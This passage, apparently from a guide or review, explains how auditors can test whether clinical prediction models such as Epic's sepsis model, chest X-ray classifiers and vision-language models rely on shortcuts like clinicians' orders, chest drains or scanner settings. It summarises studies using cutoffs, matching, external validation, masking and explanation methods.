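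The choice of proxy made a large difference. The AUROC was 0.61 with fluids alone as the proxy, hardly lower than before, but 0.53 with blood cultures alone, 0.49 with the first test order of either kind, and 0.55 with the first treatment order. Staff ordered fluids in only 29% of sepsis stays, typically at about the time the patient met the criteria, so that cutoff removed very little. An overseer who saw only the fluids result would have concluded that the model hardly depended on clinicians' actions.

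### The updated model

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Their proxy was the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. If a sepsis patient had no such order before meeting the Sepsis-3 criteria, they used the time when the patient met the criteria.

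| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Median warning before the first order | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

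The new version's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the cut, and it beat the first version at every site. This is much better evidence of early warning than the first version had, but the label makes the test easier than it looks. Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts patients as septic only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody noticed are counted as not having it. The definition can also place the onset of sepsis close to those orders, in which case the cut moves by only a few minutes and can't change the score much. Oregon seems to have been the hardest test, because the median warning time there shrank by almost seven hours and AUROC dropped the most.

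The problem is clearer in Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which tested the new version on 198,494 visits to a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89. It did not fall when the researchers excluded predictions made after the first blood culture or antibiotic order, but very few of them could be excluded this way because they had defined the onset of Sepsis-3 as the time of the culture or the antibiotics.

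When Dutta and colleagues used the first lactate order as the cutoff instead, the AUROC fell to 0.75, but a measure that gives more weight to how many flagged patients are real cases rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the cutoff also changed the mix of patients, perhaps by leaving a group in which sepsis was more common. They conclude that performance was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with their lactate result.

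The new version still raises many false alarms. At the thresholds in the table's last row, which catch 60% of sepsis cases, at least 74% of flagged visits did not involve sepsis. If an alert counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The model also has no reliable score during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis patients at each site, all of whom had met the criteria within that hour.

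### Why the drop is not the clinicians' share

The first version lost 0.15 at the cut and the second lost about 0.02. Other things also change at the cut, so these losses don't isolate the part of each model's performance that came from clinicians.

A model tested before clinicians have acted has less data to use. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and drug orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. The model also has to predict further ahead, and the analysis excludes patients whose doctors acted before the model's first prediction.

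To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell by 0.06 more. The larger drop suggests that Epic's model relied on orders, which fits with its use of antibiotics as an input. But the 0.06 difference does not measure that reliance, because the two models differ in other ways and nursing scores, like orders, can reflect worry about a patient.

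The length of time over which researchers score each patient also matters, because a patient's highest score tends to be higher when there are more scores. Suppose a useless model gives everyone a random score every 15 minutes. If patients with and without sepsis each have four hours of scores, or 16 scores, the AUROC is 0.5. If the cut leaves the sepsis patients with only two hours, they have 8 scores each. When a patient with sepsis is compared with one without, the highest of their 24 scores is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the sepsis patient in only 8 of 24 cases, and the AUROC falls to 0.33. Real scores change slowly, so the effect would be smaller, but it could help to explain how a model ends up below 0.5.

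Scoring patients with and without a condition over periods of different lengths can also inflate a model's measured performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston. They first scored sepsis patients on the eight hours before onset and everyone else on the whole stay, which lasted a median of only 4.7 hours, and found an AUROC of 0.86. When they checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction, the AUROC averaged 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every true one rose from 6 to 24. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because the studies of locally trained versions found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions over similar periods.

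An overseer can avoid most of these problems by scoring every patient at the same point in their care. For example, the researchers could take all patients who have been in hospital for six hours without any of the orders, and test how well the model and the comparison model each predict which of them will have sepsis within the next 12 hours. This shows how well each model does at that stage of care, which matters more for an early warning than the size of a drop in score.

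### When the change became recognisable

A model can do well on data from before the proxy is recorded by identifying patients who are likely to fall ill later, such as frail patients recovering from major surgery. This is useful, but it differs from detecting that a patient has already started to deteriorate. To support a claim of detection, Yang and colleagues propose an independent judgment of when the change became recognisable, meaning when the record first held enough evidence to identify it, whether or not anyone had done so.

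Reviewers judge each patient's record as it stood at fixed times, using criteria set in advance. For a patient three days after pancreatic surgery, they might see only the observations, drain fluid and laboratory results available by 06:00, and decide whether the patient is recovering as expected. They do not know what happened next or what the model predicted.

Suppose the reviewers find no recognisable change at 04:00 but do find one at 06:00, and a doctor orders a lactate test at 09:00. The change became recognisable between 04:00 and 06:00, so the staff took between three and five hours to act. How to interpret an alert depends on whether it came before the change was recognisable, between then and the test order, or after the order.

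| Time of alert | Before the lactate order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | 2 hours | The model flagged a change that was already recognisable |
| 05:00 | 4 hours | The change may or may not have been recognisable yet |
| 03:00 | 6 hours | The model made a forecast, because the change was not yet recognisable |

The 03:00 alert is the earliest, but it doesn't show that the model noticed a change. It may be a good forecast or a false alarm that happened to precede an illness, and the overseer can tell which only by checking how often illness follows such alerts. The 05:00 alert is ambiguous because the reviewers did not look at the record between 04:00 and 06:00. If they also examined the record at 04:30 and found a change, the alert would count as recognition.

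All three interpretations depend on the proxy. If a nurse had written "possible infection" at 06:30, the 07:00 alert would have come half an hour after staff recognised the problem.

One well-timed alert proves little, so Yang and colleagues set out three tests for a whole group of patients.

1. **Can reviewers identify the change reliably?** They assess a mixture of patients who did and did not become ill. To avoid hindsight, they see each record in chronological order and cannot revise earlier answers, or different reviewers judge different times. The researchers report how often the reviewers agree.
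2. **Can the model distinguish patients with a recognisable change from those without one?** This includes how many false alerts it raises for the time patients spend under observation. A change that resolves by itself still counts as a change.
3. **Does the model raise its alert before the proxy?** Among patients whose change staff later recognised, the researchers report how often the alert came first, by how long, and where it fell relative to the reviewers' interval. They repeat this with other proxies.

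The second test is needed because a model that alerts for every patient on arrival would always alert before any order. This test also needs the reviewers' judgments as its labels, because the probability that a patient will develop sepsis can differ from the probability that a recognisable change has already begun. Suppose a model correctly forecasts a 30% risk of later sepsis for one group of patients and a 70% risk for another. If everyone with a recognisable change develops sepsis and nobody else does, the probability that a change is already present is also 30% in the first group and 70% in the second. If instead 80% of those with a change and 20% of those without one develop sepsis, the same forecasts are still correct, but the probabilities of a change are 17% and 83%.

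Yang and colleagues have not tried the method on real patients, so it is unclear how well reviewers would agree. The method is also expensive, although a hospital could limit the review to a sample of patients.

### Suspicion that nobody recorded

Suppose in the same example a nurse becomes uneasy at 06:15. The nurse writes nothing down but starts taking the patient's pulse every 15 minutes. The model responds to the extra readings and raises an alert at 07:00. The alert comes after the change became recognisable and two hours before the lactate order, so the model seems to have recognised the change independently, even though the nurse was worried first.

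No cutoff based on recorded orders can remove this problem. The reviewers' judgment doesn't solve it either, because they may rely on measurements that exist only because someone was concerned. A good result before the proxy therefore means that the model was ahead of the recorded response, but the staff may already have been concerned.

An overseer can partly address this gap by running the process-only baseline on the predictions that remain after the cut. If the number and timing of pulse readings predict sepsis well, unrecorded suspicion is a serious possibility. More directly, the overseer could ask nurses and doctors at fixed times how worried they are about each patient and use their answers as the proxy. This takes effort, but it also provides expert predictions to compare with the model's at the same moments.

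### Run the model silently

During the test, the model should run on live records without showing its output to staff. If a doctor sees an alert at 07:00 and orders a lactate test at 07:10, the alert has caused the order that was supposed to show when the doctor independently recognised the illness. Across many patients, the model would seem consistently ahead of the doctors because they were responding to it.

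Visible alerts can also change the label. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and give antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those actions count towards labelling the patient as a sepsis case. The model's prediction is then scored as correct partly because of its own alert.

Wong and colleagues studied the new version while staff could see its alerts. They acknowledge that this could have inflated its accuracy, but say that the hospitals depended on sepsis alerts and could not switch them off. They also point out that sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived, and that the old version had already been raising alerts. Stable rates are only partly reassuring, because alerts could change which patients receive the label, or when, without changing the total. Two other studies ran the new version with its alerts hidden from staff. Dutta and colleagues found an overall AUROC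 of 0.89, and Tuttle and colleagues found 0.86. Visible alerts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the new version's high score, but neither of these two studies repeated the combined cut before the first order of any kind.

A silent run also tests the model on the hospital's real data feed, with its delays and missing results. It can show, for instance, how many patients fall ill before the model has enough data to score them. To find out whether the alerts help patients, the hospital has to show the alerts to some staff but not others and compare their patients' outcomes.

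## Test the model where the shortcut no longer works

Discarding predictions made after clinicians act helps only if the shortcut enters the record at a known time. The make of the scanner, for example, affects an X-ray from the start. For shortcuts like this, an overseer can test the model on cases where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the model depends on the shortcut, its score should fall. The overseer can get such cases by matching patients, using data from another hospital or altering the inputs.

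### Match patients on the suspected shortcut

In the invented hospital, an overseer who suspects that a model relies on test orders can keep all 100 ill patients and choose 100 well patients, 80 with an order and 20 without, to match the ill patients. Orders are then equally common in both groups, so the one-input model's AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.5. A model that uses the blood protein keeps its AUROC of 0.85 if the protein and the orders are unrelated within each group.

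In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran this test on the hip-fracture model that used the make of the scanner. They had trained it on 17,587 X-rays from a New York hospital group. They matched each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture to the one without a fracture that was most similar on a list of variables, then repeated the matching with longer lists.

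| Variables matched | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Also hospital variables, such as scanner, department and priority of the order | 0.52 |

The model did no better than guessing once everything was matched. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have missed the problem. A model using the hospital variables without any image scored 0.89 on the full test set, and adding the image did not improve the score.

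However, the model was deliberately simple. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, eight of which depended more on the scanner than on any other variable they recorded. This may have removed thin fracture lines. They also tested a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept far more detail. It scored 0.99 both before and after matching, although the researchers had fewer variables to match on.

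During the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 from coughs or voices. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) counted 93 papers, 44 of which reported performance above 0.90. They then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive. Their best model used recordings of people reading a sentence aloud and had an AUROC of 0.846 on a random test set.

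Most participants recruited through the national testing service had taken a test because they had symptoms. This raised the correlation between symptoms and infection to 0.66 in the study, compared with about 0.15 in the general population. The researchers built a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for every combination of age group, sex, recruitment route and six yes-or-no questions about symptoms and asthma. The model scored 0.619 on this set. Training it on matched people too raised the score only to 0.635, so the low score was not simply due to the model learning an easier signal instead of a strong one.

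Even 0.619 may overstate how well the model could detect the virus from sound. In an exploratory test of a simpler model, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. The replacements could not contain the sound of an infection, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the 0.5 expected by chance. Something else, perhaps background noise or symptoms that people did not report, still separated the groups.

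Matching requires no new patients, but it discards most of the existing ones. The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. Each further variable makes close matches harder to find, and researchers can match only on recorded variables.

### When matching removes real signal

Matching can also make a sound model look useless. Suppose the disease in the invented hospital releases the blood protein, the protein causes a rash, and doctors order the test for exactly the patients with a rash. Every patient with the protein then has an order. If the overseer matches on orders, the protein is equally common among the ill and the well, and the protein model falls to 0.5, as the one-input model does. The protein would still identify 80 of the 100 ill patients in a hospital where nobody had ordered the test.

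Epidemiologists call this overmatching. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* explains that matching on a factor linked to both the suspected cause and the outcome biases the result towards no effect, and that the bias grows as the factor's link to the suspected cause gets stronger. But ignoring such a factor produces a larger bias in the opposite direction. An overseer should therefore report the score both before and after matching, because the value of the model's own signal may lie between the two.

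What to match on depends on the purpose of the test. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a model that detects a cough is picking up a real effect of the disease. In the cough study, Coppock and colleagues deliberately removed this effect because people can report a cough in a questionnaire without any AI, and they wanted to know what the audio added. In a test set resembling the general population, the audio model scored 0.733, a model using reported symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the two combined scored 0.787. The audio was informative, but most of the information it provided was also available from reported symptoms and personal details.

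Matching in stages helps, starting with variables the disease cannot change, such as age and sex. A large drop in the model's score at that stage is good evidence of a shortcut. A drop that appears only after matching on symptoms or test orders is ambiguous. With images, a specialist can often resolve the ambiguity by looking at the matched cases. A broken hip is still visible on an X-ray when the comparison patient has also fallen, so a model that detects the fracture should keep most of its score.

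### Move the model to another hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or periods absent from its training data. The overseer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, but does need new data with comparable labels. Kelly and colleagues cite a review which found that only 6% of 516 studies of medical imaging AI had done external validation.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee copied the design of several published models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering on the film, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The model did well on held-back images from the same sources but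 lost half its performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

They also did the reverse and trained a model on the Spanish images, where both groups came from one region. That model too did well on images from the dataset it was trained on and badly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years, which may have been enough to create a shortcut.

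Performance can also drop because the new cases are harder to recognise, and DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation. Doctors tend to publish X-rays that show a disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have normal-looking lungs. Even a model that had learned the real signs of COVID-19 would therefore do worse on the Spanish images. The researchers relabelled these images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The gap in performance remained, which makes shortcuts the better explanation.

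A fixed alert threshold can also make error rates differ between hospitals, even when the model has not learned a shortcut. Kelly and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model whose specificity at a fixed threshold ranged from 57% to 100% across five datasets. A model can rank patients equally well everywhere and still need a different threshold at each hospital, so the overseer should compare AUROCs as well as error rates.

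Passing the test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because hospitals share many practices. The networks in the COVID-19 study could identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in images from hospitals not used in training. If either is linked to the label at both the training and test hospitals, it can raise the score at both. The half of the performance that remained when the networks were tested on data from Spain may therefore still come partly from shortcuts.

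A chest drain can act as a shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on an X-ray, because doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube to let the air out, and the tube is visible on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with an overall AUROC of 0.87 for this condition. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. The model scored 0.94 on cases with a drain but 0.77 on cases without one, and the patients without drains are the ones who need a diagnosis, since the others are already being treated.

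Testing this model at another hospital would not expose the problem, because doctors there use drains too. The overseer has to score the model separately on patients without drains, or balance the drains between groups. Balancing can also explain other failures. One model detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than in the other, but *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found no significant gap once men and women had drains equally often.

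Newer models seem to have the same weakness, though its size is uncertain. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On images from the same American archive, it scored 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This gap is much smaller than the older one, but the drain labels were poor. For patients without a collapsed lung, software produced the labels and reported a drain in 46% of the images. The researchers checked five images and found that the software had missed a drain in three. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which can hide a gap.

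### Hide part of the image

If the overseer can name the suspected shortcut, the simplest alteration is to edit only that. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the small letters marking the patient's left or right side between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect, so the letters themselves mattered, not just the editing.

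If the overseer hasn't identified the shortcut, they can hide the region the model should rely on. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish archive and five conditions, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs.

1. They made five versions of every image: the whole image, the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline, the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out, only the lungs, and only the rectangle.
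2. They trained separate networks on each version.
3. They tested every network on all five versions.

Networks trained and tested without the rectangle containing the lungs still scored at least 0.74 for every condition. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the networks used more than that information. In this dataset, the rest of the image therefore contains enough information to predict the labels.

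To learn what an existing model relies on, the overseer has to test that model without retraining it. For all five conditions, the networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. A radiology resident who looked at a sample of the images found only 2 of 35 cases when the lungs were hidden. One of the two was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when only the lungs are hidden.

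Some of the pattern could still be legitimate. Fluid collects at the edge of the lungs, where a mask may not cover it, and a mask along the outline leaves the shape of the lungs visible. Masked images are also unlike any in the training data, so a drop in performance may only reflect that difference. Retraining on masked images avoids this problem but produces a different model.

The masked networks also show how hard it is to interpret a failure at another hospital. On an American archive, the networks trained without the rectangle, and therefore without the lungs, scored between 0.52 and 0.58, as one would expect if they relied on shortcuts that exist only in the Spanish data. But the networks trained only on the lungs scored between 0.53 and 0.60, so the outside test hardly distinguished the two groups.

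### A glaucoma model that seemed to pass

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check for glaucoma by comparing the size of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the size of the hollow (the "cup") inside the disc.

| Part of the photograph visible | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
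| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These scores look consistent with a model that isn't using a shortcut. The networks did best when they saw only the disc, and little or no better than guessing when it was hidden.

The researchers then changed the size of the masks for only the healthy eyes or only the eyes with glaucoma. With the smallest enlargement, the AUROC of the network trained on the disc alone rose to 1.0. The network was apparently sensitive to how large the disc looked, but a large disc is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. Doctors can make the same mistake. Because disc size varies between populations, the model could do worse in groups that were rare in its training data.

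The experiment doesn't prove that the network used disc size on ordinary photographs. It may have reacted instead to the thin ring of tissue that enlarging the mask reveals, which it had never been shown before. But the table also shows worse results with the rectangle than with the exact outline, even though the rectangle includes the whole disc and a little more. This hints that the outline gave away the disc's size and shape. Hiding a region can show that a model relies on the right region, but not that it uses the right feature there.

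### Swap the image for another patient's

Replacing an X-ray with another real one avoids the strangeness of a masked image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this with AI systems that answer written questions about X-rays, such as whether a particular finding is present. They kept the question the same and swapped in the X-ray of another patient, who either matched the first patient on that finding or did not. A perfect system would keep its correct answer when the patients matched and change it when they did not.

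| System | Correct answers changed, same finding status | Correct answers changed, opposite status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 24% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 0% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 18% | 60% |

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed, so they did not depend on the finding. The other four models used the image, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the image no longer supported those answers.

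Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. A language model that received no images got 55% of all the questions right, more than LLaVA-Med or Mistral. It got 92% on one block of questions, because every finding asked about in that block was present and it nearly always answered yes. None of these systems outperformed experts. On 200 balanced cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

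These systems all had public weights, and such systems are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. *MIRAGE* (2026) included leading commercial models in a related experiment. It trained a small language model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-back questions, the small model beat all the leading multimodal models tested, which are far larger and can process images. The larger models may well have used the images, but we can't tell from their scores on that benchmark.

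### When nobody can name the shortcut

An overseer often only suspects that a score is too good. The tests differ in how much the overseer must know beforehand and in which mistakes they allow.

| Test | What the overseer must know | Shortcuts it misses | Why a sound model might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The shortcut, recorded for each patient | Anything unrecorded | The disease affects the matched variable |
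| Another hospital | Nothing about the shortcut | Those common to both hospitals | Different equipment, labels or patients |
| Hiding a region | Where the real signal should be | Those inside the region | The mask removes relevant tissue or confuses the model |

With images, hiding the relevant region is the best first test because it needs no new patients and no theory about the shortcut. If the model still does well, the overseer knows that a problem exists and roughly where to look. If it does badly, the next step is to test it on patients from another hospital, preferably one with different equipment and routines. Both ill and well patients should come from that hospital. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek give the same advice for collecting training data.

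If a test suggests a shortcut, the overseer can try to identify it from the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem this way, when a radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that the model had missed and noticed that many had no drain. Software can help by grouping images that the model represents similarly and comparing the groups' error rates. In a group with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, compared with 84% in a group with few. The same method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups (29% and 26%).

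Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that comparing recorded subgroups cannot reveal differences in the image signal that no one recorded. Grouping images by the model's representations may also miss them, because training tends to make networks less sensitive to irrelevant variation.

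Another approach is to test the dataset for common shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each detect one type of shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, that shortcut is available to any model trained on those images. The networks detected both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had assembled.

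A candidate shortcut found by any of these methods is still a guess, often based on a few images. The overseer should label it across the whole test set, as the radiologist did with the drains, and then match on it or edit it to see whether the model's score changes.

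## Look at what the model is using

An overseer with access to the model can also inspect how it reaches its answers. The main methods answer different questions.

| Method | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance and heat maps | Which parts of the input affected the prediction? | They can highlight something the model ignores, and they don't show why a feature is predictive |
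| Probes | Does the model's internal activity reveal an attribute, such as the patient's sex? | A model can hold information that it doesn't use |
| Generated images | What change to this image would change the prediction? | The generator may change several things at once |

Feature importance, heat maps and probes are good for checking whether a model uses a shortcut the overseer already suspects, but much worse at revealing one that nobody suspects.

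### Heat maps of a planted shortcut

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data to see whether explanations would reveal them. In one task, models sorted X-rays of children's hands into age groups. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the youngest group's X-rays, so that a model could recognise the group by the tag. In other versions they used stripes or a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

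They called a model spurious if adding the planted signal to other images switched its answer to the linked group more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then compared three kinds of explanation.

- Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the prediction.
- Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples, such as stripes.
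- Training-example rankings list the past cases that most influenced a prediction.

A heat map that highlights the tag is poor evidence that the model uses it. In images with the tag, the heat maps of spurious models usually highlighted it, but so did those of normal models, which ignored the tag. The researchers scored each map by how closely it resembled one that highlights only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On the dog photographs, one common type of heat map averaged 0.71 for spurious models and 0.76 for normal models.

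Concept scores raised fewer false alarms and detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the researchers tested for the one in question. Neither heat maps nor concept scores reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

An auditor who does not suspect the tag may inspect only images without it. On such images, the concept scores and training-example rankings of spurious models did not differ significantly from those of normal ones. Adebayo and colleagues conclude the same about heat maps, but their evidence for this is weaker. For three of the four types of heat map, the maps of spurious and normal models did look different, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. Without a comparison between pairs of normal models, we can't tell whether the shortcut caused the difference.

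The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, after a warning about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
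| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people a little more cautious about the spurious model, but no group rejected it. Training examples made people equally cautious about both models. Only people who were warned and saw concept scores tended to reject the spurious model.

Explanations can still contain evidence of a shortcut in a form that people often can't see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple images for each of three planted signals. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether its model was spurious or normal. On explanations from models it had not seen, the classifier was right 71% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With heat maps for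 images that belonged to the group linked to the signal but lacked the signal itself, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

Their study also casts doubt on the similarity scores used by Adebayo and colleagues. In a simplified test, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 for showing a known signal, almost as high as ideal heat maps, which scored 1.

But the researchers trained the classifier on 70 models that they knew were using the planted signal. An overseer who could assemble such a collection would already know which shortcut to look for.

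### Words that give away a discharge

With text, feature importance can identify individual words. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) audits a language model that reads clinical notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 hospital stays, 438 of which ended the day after surgery.

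The researchers used SHAP, a common method for estimating how much each input raised or lowered a prediction. Words such as "discharge" and "dc" were among the most important. In notes from the day of surgery, staff often write that they expect the patient to leave the next day, so the model could simply repeat their plan. The researchers masked these words in the training notes, retrained the model and tested it on unaltered notes.

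| | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges the model caught | 68% | 57% |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Average squared error of the predicted probability | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model predicted fewer discharges and gave more accurate probabilities, as expected if the original had relied too heavily on these words. But Cho and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try masking random words, so masking of any kind might have had a similar effect. The model may also still have detected the plan from the remaining text, since masking removes only "tomorrow" from their example, "Likely home tomorrow".

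The researchers masked a word only if it was both important to the model and on their prepared list of discharge terms, so the audit could find only what they expected. It may have missed a larger problem. According to the paper's description, patients who went home the next day kept only their notes from the day of surgery, while those who stayed longer kept notes until shortly before discharge. A note about the third day after surgery would then reveal a long stay without using any word on the list. This description may be wrong, because the paper says elsewhere that all the notes came from the day of surgery. Checking the dates of the notes in each group would settle this without inspecting the model.

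Even an accurate importance score shows only which input the model uses, not why that input is predictive. If lactate has a high score, for example, the model could be using the level in the blood or the code for a missing result.

### Race recognition from X-rays

Some signals are spread across the whole image, so a heat map has no specific region to highlight. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets not used in training. Radiologists widely believe they cannot do this, although the study did not test any radiologists. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, cite a later comparison in *Science Advances* in which AI models identified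 patients' demographics better than board-certified radiologists did.

The networks can predict race, but how they do it is disputed. Gichoya and colleagues tested several explanations and found none sufficient. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses alone with at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached 0.65.

They also could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. Hiding the regions marked by heat maps lowered the AUROC, but it stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. The networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

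Gichoya and colleagues doubted that imaging practices were responsible, because the networks worked well even when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. In two of the datasets, all patients were X-rayed in the same places and by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race".

Later research weakens that presumption. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report Lotter's (2024) finding that technical settings contribute substantially to race recognition. One of these is the direction from which staff take the X-ray, which can vary between patients even on the same machine. Lotter also found that correcting for such settings narrowed the gap between groups in how often the models missed disease. Burns and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can predict race from only the number of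 pixels of each shade of grey. Those counts contain no anatomy, but they could reflect body size as well as the machine's settings.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar experiment with ultrasound videos of the heart. Predictions of age and sex remained accurate at another institution, but predictions of race did not. The researchers suggest that their model inferred race from confounders. The X-ray networks did work at other hospitals, but hospitals share many imaging practices, so those networks could also have relied on confounders. Acquisition settings probably account for part of the ability to predict race, but nobody has shown that they account for all of it.

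### Encoding is different from use

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to recognise race. A network trained to detect disease may also contain information about race, but this doesn't mean it uses race to make a diagnosis.

Researchers look for such information with a probe. They leave the disease model unchanged and collect its embedding, the list of numbers it computes for each image just before its final answer. They train a small model, the probe, to predict race from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, the disease model encodes race.

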